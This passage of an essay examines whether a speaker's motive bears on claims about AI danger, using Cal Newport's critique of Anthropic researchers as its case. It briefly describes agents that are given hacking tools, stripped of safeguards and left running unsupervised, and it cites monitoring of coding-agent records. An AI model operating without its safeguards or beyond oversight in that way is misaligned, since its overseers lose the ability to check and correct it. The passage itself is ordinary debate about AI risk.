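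A suspected motive can weaken testimony, but it doesn't turn a warning into evidence of safety. It is also often unclear what the motive would lead someone to say. An AI company about to sell shares might want investors to think its product is immensely powerful, or that it won't kill anyone. Someone who waits to hear the company before deciding which motive it has can dismiss whatever it says.

A speaker's motive matters when you have to take their word for a claim, but not when you can check their argument yourself. A locksmith who tells you that a burglar could open your front door with a hairpin may just want to sell you a lock. If he then opens the door with a hairpin, you can see that he was right, whatever his motive.

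The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport uses both kinds of reasoning against Anthropic's researchers. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport guesses that the companies pursue risky AI agents because of a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. A risk advocate could guess in return that Newport has spent so much time arguing against AI hype that he would hate to find that some of it is true. Both guesses may be right, but neither is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

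His technical argument is that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. He thinks the trouble comes from a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running unsupervised for days. He adds that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. He also doubts that such agents could become superintelligent on their own, because language models' abilities are too uneven. He will have been wrong about where the danger lies if ordinary agents with normal safeguards start causing serious incidents, but if they become much more capable without doing so, Hubinger will have to explain why.
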